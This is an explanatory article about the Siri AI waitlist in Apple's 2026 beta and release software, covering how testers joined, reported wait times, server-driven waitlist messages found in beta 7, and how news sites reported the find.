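# The Siri AI waitlist and Apple TV support found in Apple's 2026 beta software

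## What Siri AI is and how beta software reveals Apple's plans

Siri AI is the rebuilt, conversational version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Apple released it to the public in September 2026 as a beta feature of that year's operating systems. In August, while those systems were still in testing, people examining them found two signs of unannounced Apple plans. The seventh test versions of iOS 27, iPadOS 27 and macOS Golden Gate (Apple's name for macOS 27) could show a message from Apple's servers to people on the Siri AI waitlist. tvOS 27, the operating system of the Apple TV streaming box, contained references to Siri AI, which Apple had not announced for that device.

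### The June announcement

Apple introduced Siri AI on 8 June 2026 at its Worldwide Developers Conference, the yearly event where it previews new software. Apple (2026) described an assistant that can hold a conversation, take follow-up questions and look up current information on the web. It can search a user's messages, emails and photos, for instance to find a hotel confirmation number in an old email. It can use what is on the screen, so someone who has just received a text about a potluck can ask what to bring. It can also act inside apps, by drafting an email or by editing and sharing photos. A separate Siri app keeps past conversations and syncs them between a user's devices. According to *Siri AI in iOS 27*, a guide from the Apple news site MacRumors, Apple had promised some of this at its 2024 conference.

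The announcement covered the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and Vision Pro headset, with AirPods and CarPlay as other ways to talk to the assistant. It did not include Apple TV, although Apple's *WWDC26* (2026) lists tvOS among the systems Apple previewed that day.

"Beta" has two uses here. A beta of iOS 27 is a test version of the whole operating system, which the finished version replaces. Siri AI has its own beta label, and Apple still calls the feature "Siri AI (Beta)" on its support page for the finished 27.0 systems.

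Accounts agree that Siri AI runs on Apple's own models and that Google helped to make them, but they differ on how. In a second press release of 8 June, on Apple Intelligence (its name for all its AI features, including Siri AI), Apple (2026) called the models "custom-built in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models". Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reports more specifically that Apple used Gemini models to train its own. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple's Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* also describes the server models as Apple's rather than Gemini, but refined with data from Google. Apple's own list of its training data includes public, licensed and synthetic material and does not mention Google.

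### From question to answer

When a user asks Siri AI for the door code that a friend texted last week, a component called the system orchestrator coordinates the work. It can draw on the Spotlight index, the device's catalogue of the user's content, and on the App Toolbox, which picks out app functions that might help. Both work entirely on the device. An AI model, which may run on the device or on a server, interprets the question and composes the reply.

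Apple lists two on-device models on its machine learning research site. The smaller has 3 billion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. The larger has 20 billion, too many for a phone to hold in working memory at once, so the device keeps the full model in flash storage and loads only the part each request needs, with 1 to 4 billion parameters active at a time. Only Apple's more powerful recent devices can run the larger model, which provides more expressive voices and more accurate dictation.

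Requests too demanding for on-device models go to Private Cloud Compute, a server system Apple introduced in 2024. It runs three models: a general one, one for images, and a stronger one for complex reasoning and tasks that involve using software tools. The strongest runs on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes this as the first time the system has run outside Apple's own buildings. Apple promises that the servers do not store personal data or expose it to anyone, including Apple, and it publishes the server software so that outside researchers can check. The Google-hosted part initially lacked some protections, which Apple planned to phase in over the summer while testers were already using the betas.

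Server time is limited in a way that on-device work is not, and Apple sets daily limits on features that depend on its server models, including Siri AI. Limited capacity is also the usual explanation for the waitlist, which users join in Settings before Apple turns on Siri AI. Ben Lovejoy of the news site 9to5Mac gives this as a likely reason in *Prepare to wait for Siri AI access when iOS 27 launches*.

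After a user clears the waitlist, the device still has to download its models. These need up to 8 GB of space, or up to 14 GB on devices that run the larger model, according to Apple's support page. The device and Siri must be set to the same language, and switching Siri's language can make Apple Intelligence unavailable until the new language has downloaded. Some testers got stuck at this stage. In a thread on Apple's developer forum, *iPhone 16 Pro failing to install new Siri Beta*, a reply signed by Apple's developer relations team said that the old Siri icon next to the message "Adding support for Siri is in progress" usually meant the download had stalled. A later beta, iOS 27.2, fixed the problem for one participant.

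The device also works through its own files and messages to build an index that Siri can search. Siri can't answer the question about the door code until the device has indexed the friend's message, however good the model is. Content in other companies' apps enters the index only if their developers have connected those apps to Spotlight.

Slow indexing apparently did not delay admission from the waitlist, though early testers often wondered whether it did. In the forum thread *Wait Time for Siri AI waitlist*, one tester who had just gained access wrote that indexing was unrelated, and another, let in after about 48 hours, had the same impression. Neither could see how Apple ran the queue, but the design supports their view, since indexing happens on the device and Apple controls admission.

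### Who could get it

The oldest iPhones that can run Siri AI are the iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max of 2023. Many older phones can install iOS 27 but not run Siri AI, since iOS 27 supports models back to the iPhone 11, according to Engadget's *Only these iPhone models are getting the new Siri AI this fall*. iPads and Macs need an M1 chip or later, with exceptions such as the iPad mini with the A17 Pro. Apple's two press releases of 8 June give different minimums for the Apple Watch. The release on Siri AI lists Series 10, while the one on Apple Intelligence lists Series 9. The watch also needs a compatible iPhone nearby.

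Siri AI worked only in English at first. At its September iPhone event, Apple promised to add French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish the following month, according to Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*. Apple announced on 26 October that more languages were available.

In the European Union, Apple withheld Siri AI from the iPhone and iPad but not from the Mac or Vision Pro. EU Apple Watches cannot have it either, because the watch must be paired with an iPhone that has Siri AI, according to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026). Sources conflict on this because Apple's main Siri AI release listed the watch among the devices that would get the feature in the EU. Apple blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, an EU law meant to open large technology platforms to competitors. Apple said regulators wanted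 rival assistants to have the same deep access to users' data and apps from the first day, and rejected a plan to phase in that access over 18 months.

The exclusion in China is wider and covers every device type. Apple said that Siri AI would not be available there while it worked through regulatory requirements. According to Apple's support page, Apple Intelligence, which Siri AI depends on, does not work on devices bought in mainland China. It also does not work on devices bought elsewhere when the user is in mainland China and has an Apple account registered there.

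### How outsiders inspect a beta

Apple releases its major software updates on a yearly schedule. Developers get the first beta on the day of the June conference, volunteers from the public join in July, and the finished systems arrive in the autumn, normally in September. MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026) set out that timetable on 8 June, and Apple kept to it. The first public beta came out on 13 July, as Hall (2026) reported in 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 public beta is here with Siri AI, iPhone speed upgrades*. The seventh developer beta followed on 24 August and the finished release on 14 September. Smaller updates then have their own betas, and by mid-November testers already had the second beta of iOS 27.3.

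Each of these betas puts Apple's unfinished software on other people's devices. The simplest way to find what is new is to unpack a beta and the version before it, then have a program list every file that was added, removed or changed. Much of the content is readable. Developers usually keep the text of buttons and messages in separate files from the program code to make translation easier, so a beta may contain plain English text for a screen that no user can open yet. Programmers also tend to give settings names that describe what they do. A name, text or setting that points to a feature not yet available is called a code reference.

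Inspectors can also run the beta and watch what it does. The system logs its own activity, and a computer placed between the device and the internet can record which servers the device contacts. Encryption normally hides the data they exchange, but the address alone may be informative, since companies often set up a separate address, or server endpoint, for each kind of information a device requests.

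Evidence gathered in these ways comes in three grades. The most reliable is what the software contains, because anyone with the same beta can open the same file and check. But the contents don't always reflect Apple's plans. Apple's operating systems share much of their code, so a name can appear in one system only because another uses it, and developers leave behind code from features they have dropped.

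Seeing a feature run is better evidence that it works, but only under the conditions tested. For example, an iPhone 17 Pro in France and one in Canada can both run iOS 27, but only the one in Canada will offer Siri AI. If a server controls the feature, Apple can also change the result without issuing a new beta.

Inferences about Apple's plans are the weakest kind of evidence from beta software, but they usually make the headline. Lovejoy's article on beta 7 reports that the software contains new code for waitlist messages, then concludes that the public would face a waitlist in September. That forecast could be wrong even if the article describes the code accurately. Lovejoy signaled this uncertainty with "it appears", a qualifier that other sites can easily drop when they repeat a story.

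Reports that look like plain observation can also contain inference. A tester whose iPhone never received Siri AI posted system logs in the developer forum thread *iOS 27 beta 3/4*. In the logs, a check ran hundreds of times and returned "false" each time. The tester took this to mean that the phone was not even trying to enrol. But the check's name refers to access *not* being granted. On that reading, "false" would mean that access had been granted and the problem was elsewhere.

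## The waitlist in the first iOS 27 beta, June 2026

On 5 June 2026, three days before Apple announced Siri AI, Mark Gurman of Bloomberg reported that people who wanted to try new features might face a "waitlist of some sort". Apple was also calling the new Siri a "beta" and a "preview" internally, which suggested to Gurman that the company would not market it as finished software. Other sites repeated the report the same day. Miller (2026), in *iOS 27*, wrote that the new Siri might have a waitlist at launch.

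iDrop News' *You May Need to Wait in Line for iOS 27’s New Siri* said that developers would probably face the waitlist too, in whichever beta first included the new Siri, and that the assistant would probably start in US English only. It added that getting the new Siri in the first beta would be a pleasant surprise. Siri AI did arrive in the first beta, with a waitlist for developers, and any regional variety of English should work, according to Cult of Mac's *How to join the waitlist and get the new Siri AI early*.

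Apple released beta 1 shortly after the keynote on 8 June. Within hours, Christoffel (2026) reported in *iOS 27 beta has a waitlist for accessing new Siri AI* that testers had to join a waitlist to use Siri AI. This confirmed that Apple had built a waitlist, but Apple could still have dropped it after testing, so the public might not have to join one in the autumn.

Siri AI was in the beta, and some testers, including a PhoneArena writer, were using it on the first day. PhoneArena's *Want the new Siri AI?* (2026) read too much into the waitlist. It described the assistant as apparently not ready and called its supposed absence from the beta a possible bad omen.

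### What a tester did and saw

Testers who installed the beta still got the old Siri at first, with its glowing ring around the screen. To request the new version, they opened Settings, went to the Siri menu and tapped "Try New Siri". A screen headed "Siri with Apple Intelligence" described the new features and had a blue "Join Waitlist" button at the bottom. After they tapped that button and then "Continue", the Siri menu showed "Joined Waitlist".

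One request seems to have covered every device on an Apple account. iDownloadBlog's *How to get the new Siri AI on iPhone, iPad, and Mac* (2026) describes joining on an iPad and then finding "Joined Waitlist" on an iPhone and a Mac that used the same account.

Apple promised a notification when the new Siri was ready. A banner might also appear at the top of Settings, and iDownloadBlog advised checking the Siri menu now and then in case neither appeared. iDrop News' *Siri Finally Grows Up* describes how its writer missed the notification while out shopping and first noticed the change after swiping down to search and finding Siri's new interface instead. Other testers tapped "Try New Siri" a second time and went through two more introductory screens before reaching one labelled "Siri (Beta)".

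iPhone in Canada's *Downloaded the iOS 27 Beta?* (2026) describes Apple's approval of each request as manual, but some people got in within minutes of joining, which looks more like an automatic process.

Because the models downloaded only after approval, a tester could get through the waitlist and still not have Siri AI. In the Apple developer forum thread *Accessing Siri AI on iOS 27 beta 1*, one tester wrote that the waitlist status had disappeared and "Try New Siri" now worked, but the phone then went back to the old assistant. The new Siri app was missing from the home screen, and when the tester opened it through a link typed into Safari, it showed only "Siri Update in Progress". The tester concluded that the phone was through the waitlist but had not received the new Siri. A stalled download could explain this, but the post doesn't establish the cause.

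### The 2024 waitlist

Apple used a very similar waitlist when it began testing Apple Intelligence in the iOS 18.1 beta in the summer of 2024. Testers opened Settings, tapped a button to join and waited for a notification. 9to5Mac reported in September 2024 that one request covered all of a user's devices, and that each device downloaded its models after Apple had granted access.

Those waits were mostly short. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) put them at up to a few hours in early August, a few days into testing. iMore's *Apple Intelligence has finally arrived with first iOS 18.1 beta* also found that most people were getting in quickly. When iOS 18.1 reached the public that October, Apple's support page said that access usually came within a few hours, according to Brome's (2024) *Apple Intelligence Launches in Beta, Requires Opt-In and Waitlist*. But in the developer forum thread *Apple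 Intelligence Still Showing “joined waitlist”*, an iPhone 16 Pro Max owner who had joined on 20 September was still waiting on the 23rd.

This history shaped expectations in June 2026. On the day of the keynote, MacRumors' *How to Get iOS 27's New Siri AI* said Apple hadn't indicated how long the wait would be, but suggested it could be only hours for some of the first developers to update. Several testers on the forum remembered getting Apple Intelligence in about two hours and couldn't understand why Siri AI was taking more than a day.

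They might have expected less if they had remembered Apple's other waitlist of 2024, which was for the image features of iOS 18.2, including the picture generator Image Playground. Many people waited days or weeks for access, according to iDrop News.

### How long the June waits were

People who joined the waitlist on the first day had the shortest waits. A writer who installed the beta as soon as the keynote ended got in after less than an hour, according to PhoneArena's *Don't expect instant access to Siri AI when stable iOS 27 drops* (2026). Cult of Mac's writer waited an hour or two. iDownloadBlog's writer waited more than a day, but knew of people who got in after a few minutes.

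Testers on Apple's developer forum reported much longer waits. One who had joined the waitlist about 90 minutes after the keynote got access after around 48 hours, but others were still waiting after that long. People in the thread *Siri waitlist* reported waits of four days, five days and a week. In the thread *Siri AI*, a developer who had been on the list since the release had also waited a week. The longest waits in *Wait Time for Siri AI waitlist* were 9, 11 and 12 days, and none of those three people had access when they posted.

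In late August, two news sites gave different figures for the beta waits. MacRumors' *Siri AI Will Have a Waitlist When iOS 27 Launches* (2026) put them at up to a week for some people. Lovejoy wrote that many testers had reported one to two weeks. The forum posts show that some waits lasted longer than a week, but they can't show how common those were.

These reports also can't be used to work out an average wait, mainly because people who wait a long time have more reason to post. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 testers got in within a day and the other 100 waited a week. If one in a hundred of the quick group and one in four of the slow group wrote about it, there would be 9 reports of a short wait and 25 of a long one. Nearly three-quarters of the reports would describe a week's wait, although only a tenth of the testers had one. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside Apple knows the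 real ones. The journalists' reports probably overrepresent short waits, since journalists who cover Apple tend to install a beta on the day it comes out.

Many of the posts also describe waits that had not finished. "12 and counting" means at least 12 days, and if the tester never came back to the thread, the full wait is unknown. The same person may post at two days and again at four. Some reports are unreliable. One person in *Siri waitlist* complained of waiting for over a week, then said in the next sentence that they had joined 48 hours earlier. Others may have counted time after Apple had approved them, while their devices were still downloading the models.

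Reported waits ranged from an hour or less to at least 12 days, a much wider spread than most accounts of the iOS 18.1 beta describe.

### The testers' theories

With so wide a spread and no explanation from Apple, testers tried to work out how the company was choosing people.

Several sources suggested that Apple admitted people in the order they joined. Cult of Mac warned that those who updated later might wait longer, and BGR's *How To Get Siri AI In The iOS 27 Public Beta* (2026) said that people who joined sooner would get in sooner. In the forum thread *Siri Waitlisted Come On*, a frustrated developer claimed that only people who had downloaded the beta in the first ten minutes had access, while those who took half an hour were still waiting.

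The reports don't fit a strict queue. One tester in *Wait Time for Siri AI waitlist* signed up as soon as the list opened and was still on it 48 hours later, while Cult of Mac's writer joined within an hour of the beta's release and got in by the end of that day. The tester was asking about waits in the UK, so location might have mattered, though Apple never said so. The BGR writer's experience is even harder to reconcile with the advice to join early. That writer installed the beta a week late and waited no more than 72 hours, so got in by about 18 June. Someone who joined on keynote day and was still waiting 12 days later would have been on the list until at least 20 June.

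Joining early may still have helped on the first day, when all the waits of an hour or two seem to have occurred. The reports show no clear advantage after that.

Finishing indexing was neither required for access to Siri AI nor enough to get it, though many testers suspected that indexing was holding them up. Indexing and the wait were easy to connect because they often began on the same day and could both last for days. iDrop News offered indexing as a possible second reason for the waitlist, but its writer got Siri AI before their own devices had finished. So did a tester in *I’ve been waiting for Siri AI for 48 hours*, who wrote "got accepted but still indexing". The developer who complained about the first ten minutes, however, was still on the waitlist after nearly 48 hours, even though their phone had finished indexing. Apple could have required partial indexing, but no report points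 to that.

The developer in the *Siri AI* thread who had waited a week wrote that newer devices finished indexing faster and got through, while an iPhone 15 Pro or an iPad with an M1 chip had to wait even after indexing was done. But owners of newer phones were waiting too. In *Wait Time for Siri AI waitlist*, someone with an iPhone 17 Pro Max, one of Apple's newest models, had requested access right after the keynote and still didn't have it. In another thread, the owner of an iPhone 16 Pro Max reported waiting more than 50 hours. A person could also join the waitlist on an iPad and see it on a Mac, which is hard to reconcile with a preference for particular devices. Newer devices might have had a slight advantage, but a handful of posts is too few to show one.

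Other testers thought Apple was letting people in in waves, which fits the timing better than the other theories. Several people got in during the first hours, and more followed about two days later. One person got access after installing beta 2, which might have been another wave or a coincidence. But if each wave took everyone who had joined by a certain time, people who joined on the same afternoon should have got in together, and they did not. A tester who joined 90 minutes after the keynote had access at around 48 hours, while another who joined at about 5 pm Eastern time that day was still waiting after 52 hours. Apple could also have picked people at random for each wave, as some testers suspected. Forum posts can't rule that out, because almost any pattern of waits would be consistent with random selection.

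Some people tried to get access sooner. One tester restarted the phone in airplane mode, switched its region to Canada and back, and used a typed command to turn the new Siri on briefly. Official access arrived about an hour after the last of these steps, and the tester posted them in case they helped others. Another participant replied that the steps probably hadn't made any difference. The tester had already waited about three days, so the timing could have been a coincidence.

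Until Apple added messages set by its servers in beta 7, the screen showed only "Joined Waitlist". The developer in the *Siri AI* thread asked whether there was any way to see one's place in line, "if there even is one". There wasn't, and the beta didn't estimate the wait either. Calling Apple didn't help the developer in *Siri Waitlisted Come On*. Developer support passed the call to AppleCare, Apple's customer support service, which suggested calling developer support.

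## The waitlist messages found in beta 7, August 2026

Beta 7, released on 24 August, added a way for Apple to tell people on the waitlist more than just that they had joined. That day pdfu, a member of the MacRumors forums, posted two additions from the new betas: an item named `linwoodWaitTimeMessage` and a server endpoint from which a device can request a waitlist message.

pdfu also posted the message that Apple's server was sending at the time, which gave no waiting time. Most of the news coverage left this out and told readers to expect estimates.

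MacRumors ran a story on the find the same day and credits pdfu. In an early copy, MacRumors credited someone called Mactracker instead.

### What the names mean

The last three words of the name `linwoodWaitTimeMessage` refer to a message about waiting time. The item probably stores the text the software gets from the server, though the name alone isn't enough to confirm that.

Linwood is Apple's internal name for the technology under the rebuilt Siri, according to Bloomberg. Gurman, in *Apple’s latest attempt to launch new Siri hit snags*, wrote in February 2026 that the assistant had "an entirely new architecture dubbed Linwood". 9to5Mac's *Apple considers Google Gemini to power next-gen Siri, internal AI ‘bake-off’ underway* (2025) quotes an earlier Bloomberg report that Apple was building two versions of the new Siri: Linwood, which used Apple's own models, and Glenwood, which ran on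 outside technology. By February 2026 the distinction had blurred, because the models behind Linwood included technology from Google's Gemini team.

heise online's *New Siri not in iOS 26.4 after all?* also gives the name, but it follows Gurman's account closely and so adds little independent support. pdfu's find adds more, since it puts the word in Apple's own software, attached to a waitlist for Siri.

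The item in the iOS 27 beta uses the Linwood name, but in February Gurman connected Linwood with features planned for iOS 26.4 and gave Campo as the code name for the chatbot-like Siri planned for iOS 27. The two projects may have shared an architecture, or programmers may have kept a familiar name. In either case, the name is weak evidence of which models answer a user's question.

The endpoint is easier to interpret. Its address starts with `v1`, a common label for the first version of a service. This is followed by `devices` and the device's UDID, or unique device identifier, a string of characters that belongs to one particular iPhone, iPad or Mac. The rest, `features/ai.enhanced-siri/waitlist/message`, requests a message about the waitlist for an enhanced Siri.

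System logs in the forum thread *iOS 27 beta 3/4* show that Apple's software was already checking something with a similar name, "EnhancedSiriDisablement". Readers can therefore be fairly sure which feature the endpoint serves, even if they distrust the reporting on Linwood.

### How a message reaches the screen

After a user joins the waitlist in Settings, the device sends the endpoint a request with the device's identifier in the address. Apple's server replies with a line of text, which the device displays. If no reply comes, the device shows fallback text included in the operating system. pdfu described this on a Mac, where the fallback text refers to "your Mac". iPhones and iPads presumably have their own versions.

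Apple can change the message without a software update because the wording is on its server. To change the fallback text, Apple would have to release a new version of the operating system, and people would have to install it. The finding doesn't show how often a device requests the message from the server, so new wording might not appear immediately.

Apple could also use the identifier to send different messages to different devices. pdfu described the messages as specific to the user and the device. The address supports the claim about the device, but it has no place for a user's name or account, so Apple would have to recognise the user some other way, such as through the account signed in on the device. The server could also ignore the identifier and send everyone the same message.

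Apple might want to adjust the text as the expected wait changes. Suppose 12 million devices are waiting and Apple admits 3 million a day, so the last device waits four days. If Apple can admit 4 million a day instead, the last device waits three days, and a four-day estimate written into the installed software would be out of date. The queue would probably be gone by the time Apple had released a corrected version and people had installed it.

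If Apple admits devices in order, the right estimate also depends on a device's position. At 3 million a day, a device halfway down the list gets in after two days, so a single message for everyone would overstate most people's waits. If Apple instead picked 3 million at random each day, any device might get in on any of the four days, and Apple couldn't give a more exact estimate. The June waits did not fit a strict queue, so a precise personal estimate may have been harder to offer than it sounded.

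### No wait time in the reply

When pdfu checked, the server's message said users would be notified "when the new version of Siri is available for your device". The fallback text on the Mac was nearly identical, with "your Mac" in place of "your device". Testers had read much the same thing on the first day of the beta in June, when 9to5Mac reported that Apple would notify people once the new Siri was available for their iPhone. The beta 7 messages gave them no more information about the wait.

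The slight difference in wording helps show whether the new system is working. A Mac that shows "your device" has presumably received the server's text, while one that shows "your Mac" is using its own. The screens are otherwise nearly identical.

So pdfu's find showed that Apple could give people an estimate. It did not show that Apple would.

The best evidence that Apple meant to tell people how long they would wait is the item's name. Calling it a *wait time* message suggests that someone at Apple had considered mentioning time. But names often stay the same after plans change, and the endpoint requests only a "message". Apple could use it to say that demand was high or that a problem had delayed everyone, without giving a number of days.

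Further inspection of the betas would not have settled whether Apple planned to give wait estimates. The wording is on a server, so the software doesn't need to contain a sentence with a gap for the number of days, and the absence of one isn't evidence either way. If Apple had stored such a sentence on each device, inspectors could have found it, and it would have been good evidence that Apple planned to fill the gap. Only a reply with a time in it would have shown that Apple was giving estimates, and Apple could have started sending those at any time or never sent them.

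### Whether the find pointed to a public waitlist

The find was better evidence that the public would face a waitlist in September, but the presence of waitlist code added little to that evidence. Testers had been joining a waitlist since June, so the August betas would have needed code to run it even if Apple had planned to drop the list on release day.

Apple was still adding to the waitlist system in beta 7, three weeks before it released the finished software. Late betas mostly fix bugs, and iClarified's *Apple Releases iOS 27 Beta 7 and iPadOS 27 Beta 7* (2026) describes this one as an update with bug fixes and performance improvements. A new endpoint takes some work on both the device and the server. It would be strange to do that work for a waitlist that was about to disappear. Nicolas (2026), in *Neue Siri*, an article on the German site ifun.de, also took the new messages as a sign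 that Apple wanted to keep the waitlist after the official launch.

The waitlist messages had other possible explanations. They could have been meant for people joining the beta test, which was still accepting new testers. Apple had released a new public beta on the same day as beta 7, as PhoneArena noted. Apple might also have wanted a public waitlist ready in case demand was too high, without having decided to use it.

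A public waitlist was already a reasonable guess before beta 7. In June, MacRumors had relayed Gurman's view that a waitlist might limit access to some of the new Siri features when iOS 27 arrived in September, and Apple had used a waitlist for the public release of Apple Intelligence in 2024. After pdfu's find in beta 7, it was a good guess. Apple launched Siri AI with a waitlist on 14 September, as AppleInsider's *How to join the Siri AI waitlist in iOS 27* (2026) reported that day.

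The messages did not show how long the public would have to wait. That would depend on how many people joined and how quickly Apple admitted them, and the software contained neither figure.

### How news sites reported it

pdfu had written that Apple could use the messages to let people know how long they "might have to wait". News sites reported both the waitlist and the estimates with more confidence than that, though not all to the same degree.

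MacRumors used "will" in its headline, *Siri AI Will Have a Waitlist When iOS 27 Launches*, but "it appears" in the opening paragraph. It then stated as fact that Apple will use "dynamic wait time messages", but wrote that it "looks like" people will get "a clear estimate". Nothing in the server's reply, which MacRumors did not mention, supported the word "clear". MacRumors did note that there was no indication yet of how long the public might wait.

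MacRumors had been more careful in the spring. *4 New Apple Intelligence Features Found in Apple Code* (2026) predicted, among other things, that Safari would name tab groups automatically and that Wallet would make digital passes from scanned tickets. It warned that it was interpreting names in code, so the features might work differently or miss iOS 27 altogether. The August story had firmer evidence, because pdfu had a reply from a working server as well as names, but it gave no similar warning about the estimates.

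At 9to5Mac, Lovejoy hedged the claim about the waitlist twice, with "it appears" and "it looks like", but between the two wrote without hedging that readers won't have immediate access. Lovejoy quoted pdfu's opening sentence and described the code as "intended to provide an estimate", which is a fair guess about Apple's purpose. The next paragraph refers to "the time estimate" from the server as though the server were already sending one.

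PhoneArena omitted the hedges and told iPhone owners that Apple would ask them to join a waitlist. Lovejoy had suggested that Apple "likely" used the beta waitlist to work out how much server capacity it needed. PhoneArena also changed this to say that Apple had "reportedly" done so, which makes it sound as if someone had information from inside the company.

AppleInsider's *You'll have to wait in line for Siri AI in iOS 27* (2026), like the MacRumors article, had a firm headline but a softer summary, which warned only that readers "may not have access" at first. Business Today's *Apple’s new AI Siri on iOS 27 may not be available* (2026) had a cautious headline, but it relied on MacRumors for the details and repeated that Apple was expected to show wait-time messages. It did not explain what the server was actually sending.

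Nicolas did report the find, in an article that also links to the forum discussion. According to the article, Apple was not yet giving a specific period and only promised to notify people. The word "yet" (*noch* in the German) implies that a specific period would follow. The headline is as firm as the one on MacRumors, saying that Siri AI would start with a wait in the United States too.

Two days after the beta, eWeek's *Apple’s AI-Powered Siri Could Launch With a Waitlist in iOS 27* (2026) noted that Apple had not confirmed a public waitlist. It described the new system as "capable of" giving estimates, and the evidence supported no stronger claim. It also cautioned that a waitlist would not prove Apple was short of computing capacity, and that the waits of one or two weeks during testing were not a reliable guide to September, when far more people would be trying to get in.

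Some readers of the MacRumors story mainly wanted to know whether they would have to join the waitlist again. One complained that testers would not even get to skip it as thanks for helping Apple clean up the software. The user pdfu replied that people who already had Siri AI did not need to rejoin. pdfu cited no statement from Apple, but the answer makes sense because Apple had already approved those testers and had no obvious reason to withdraw approval when they installed the finished version of iOS 27.

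## The public waitlist, September to November 2026

Apple released iOS 27, iPadOS 27 and macOS Golden Gate on 14 September 2026. In its announcement that day, Apple (2026) wrote that Siri AI was "now rolling out as a beta in English". This wording allowed for a delay, but the passage about Siri AI did not mention a waitlist. AppleInsider told readers the same day that they would have to join one before Apple gave them access.

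### How people joined

Users who installed iOS 27 had to join the waitlist themselves by opening Settings, going to the Siri menu and tapping "Try Siri AI (Beta)". Anyone who had turned Siri off might need to turn it on first, according to the BGR article *How Long Does The New Siri AI Take To Activate* (deCourville, 2026). Apple's support document said at the time that tapping the button added the user to the waitlist, and that the download would begin when the wait was over. *Siri AI* (Danshi Hack, 2026), an article on a Japanese site, compares that wording with a later version. Setup also involved choosing a voice, letting Siri learn to recognise the user's own voice, and reviewing some privacy settings.

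Some people seem to have expected Siri AI to arrive with iOS 27. MacRumors' *Reminder* (2026), published the day after the launch, addressed iPhone owners who had installed the update and were wondering where Siri AI and the separate Siri app were. They had to join the waitlist to get either.

This makes the reported waits harder to interpret. Someone who installed iOS 27 on 14 September, found the button on the 19th and got access on the 21st could truthfully report a week without Siri AI, despite spending only two days on the waitlist.

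### No clear sign of a wait estimate

Beta 7 had given Apple a way to tell people how long they would wait, but it is unclear from the public evidence whether Apple ever used it.

Most people probably did not see an estimate. Twelve days after the launch, deCourville wrote that it was unclear how long Apple would keep people on the waitlist, and looked for an answer on Reddit and Apple's community forum. One of the Reddit threads asked people how long they had waited. If iPhones had generally shown a number of days, an article about how long Siri AI takes to arrive would surely have mentioned it, and fewer people would have needed to ask others. Danshi Hack's account of the support document doesn't mention an estimate either.

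Some people could still have seen an estimated wait, since Apple could change the message at any time and perhaps vary it between devices. A genuine screenshot of an estimate would confirm this, but screenshots without one can't rule it out.

According to deCourville, an Apple representative told a Reddit user who had asked about the wait that support staff could not see the Siri AI waitlist or give any more information. The story is second-hand, but it resembles that of the developer whom two Apple support departments referred back and forth in June. Apple may well have run the waitlist automatically and given its support staff no way to see it, though others at Apple presumably could.

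### Waits in the first 12 days

On 21 September, a week after the launch, Wankhede (2026) reported in Engadget's *Why Is There A Waitlist For Siri AI In iOS 27?* that the waitlist was still slowing the arrival of Siri AI. The most detailed account of the waits is deCourville's, from 26 September. Some Reddit users said they had waited more than 24 hours, and others up to 48. A user of Apple's community forum reported a six-day wait.

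The article contradicts itself about the longest wait. Its summary gives a range of a few hours to nearly a week, while its text says a couple of hours to "several weeks". The public waitlist had opened only 12 days earlier, so only people who joined during the beta could have waited several weeks, and the article doesn't describe any such case. The summary better fits the individual reports, in which the longest wait is six days.

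deCourville thought that indexing was probably one reason for the six-day wait. A banner reading "Optimizing Search and Siri" means that the iPhone is still rebuilding its search index. But several testers in June got access before their devices had finished indexing, and nothing suggests that Apple changed this for the public. The forum user's phone may have been indexing during those six days without that having any effect on the waitlist.

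The article's date also limits which waits it could cover. By 26 September, nobody in the public could have finished a wait of more than 12 days, and anyone who had joined on the 20th could have finished a wait of six days at most. If half of the people who joined got access after one day and the other half after 14 days, every finished wait reported by then would have been one day long, and the slower half would have appeared only in complaints from people who were still waiting. The early date therefore makes the waits look shorter than they were. As in June, people with long waits were also more likely to post about them, which makes the waits look longer, and there is no way to tell which effect was stronger.

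Six days is half the longest wait reported in June, when one tester was still on the list after 12 days. This is a little surprising, since far more people could request access in September. Apple may have prepared more capacity for the public launch, or the longest waits may have gone unreported.

### Why Apple rationed access

Most outsiders who offered a reason for the waitlist pointed to the load on Apple's servers. In a comment under the August story on MacRumors, pdfu wrote that the waitlist helps Apple manage traffic to Private Cloud Compute, which pdfu said was involved in most Siri AI requests beyond the basic ones. According to deCourville, Reddit users and longtime Apple observers also suspected that the company was releasing Siri AI in stages to ease the load. All of them were guessing, even pdfu, who had skillfully worked out how the waitlist operated but was unlikely to have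 found Apple's reasons for it in the code.

Apple's daily limits show that it has to ration server time. When Apple changed the waitlist rules in November, its support document still listed daily limits for some features that use its servers, and the company planned to sell expanded access later, according to *Apple Removes Siri AI Waitlist in iOS 27, Making Access Easier* (Vegvari, 2026). Either a waitlist or a daily limit can reduce server load. In a hypothetical case where 10 million people had Siri AI and each could make 50 server requests a day, Apple's servers would receive at most 500 million requests a day. Apple could halve that by admitting only 5 million people or by allowing each person 25 requests. It could therefore drop the waitlist and still have some protection against overload from the daily limits.

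Caution is another possible reason. In June, iThinkDifferent's *How to get Siri AI in iOS 27 beta* (2026) suggested that a waitlist let Apple expand access gradually while it tested performance and reliability, and iPhone in Canada called the waitlist a "cautious rollout strategy". Both were writing about the developer beta, but the argument applies to the public too. A fault that affects one person in 10,000 would probably not show up among 2,000 testers, but it would affect about 100 of the first million public users, enough for Apple to notice and fix it before admitting everyone else.

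Siri AI's beta label alone can't explain the waitlist, because Siri AI was still a beta in November, when Apple stopped making everyone wait. If caution was the reason for the waitlist, Apple must have become confident enough about reliability to open access before it was ready to call the feature finished.

Apple has not directly explained why it used a waitlist, but since early November its support document has reserved the waitlist for periods of high demand. That fits a shortage of capacity better than caution about an unfinished feature. The document doesn't specify whether any shortage was on Private Cloud Compute or on the servers that deliver the models to devices.

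### The size of the download

The other reason pdfu gave for the waitlist was that Apple had to manage model downloads of more than 10 GB per device. The download began only after approval, so the waitlist did control this traffic, whether or not Apple created it for that purpose.

If 10 million devices each downloaded 10 GB, the total would be 100 million GB, or 100 petabytes. If all the downloads started and finished on the same day, Apple's network would have to deliver an average of about 9.3 terabits (trillion bits) per second, at 8 bits per byte. Over seven days, the average would be about 1.3 terabits per second.

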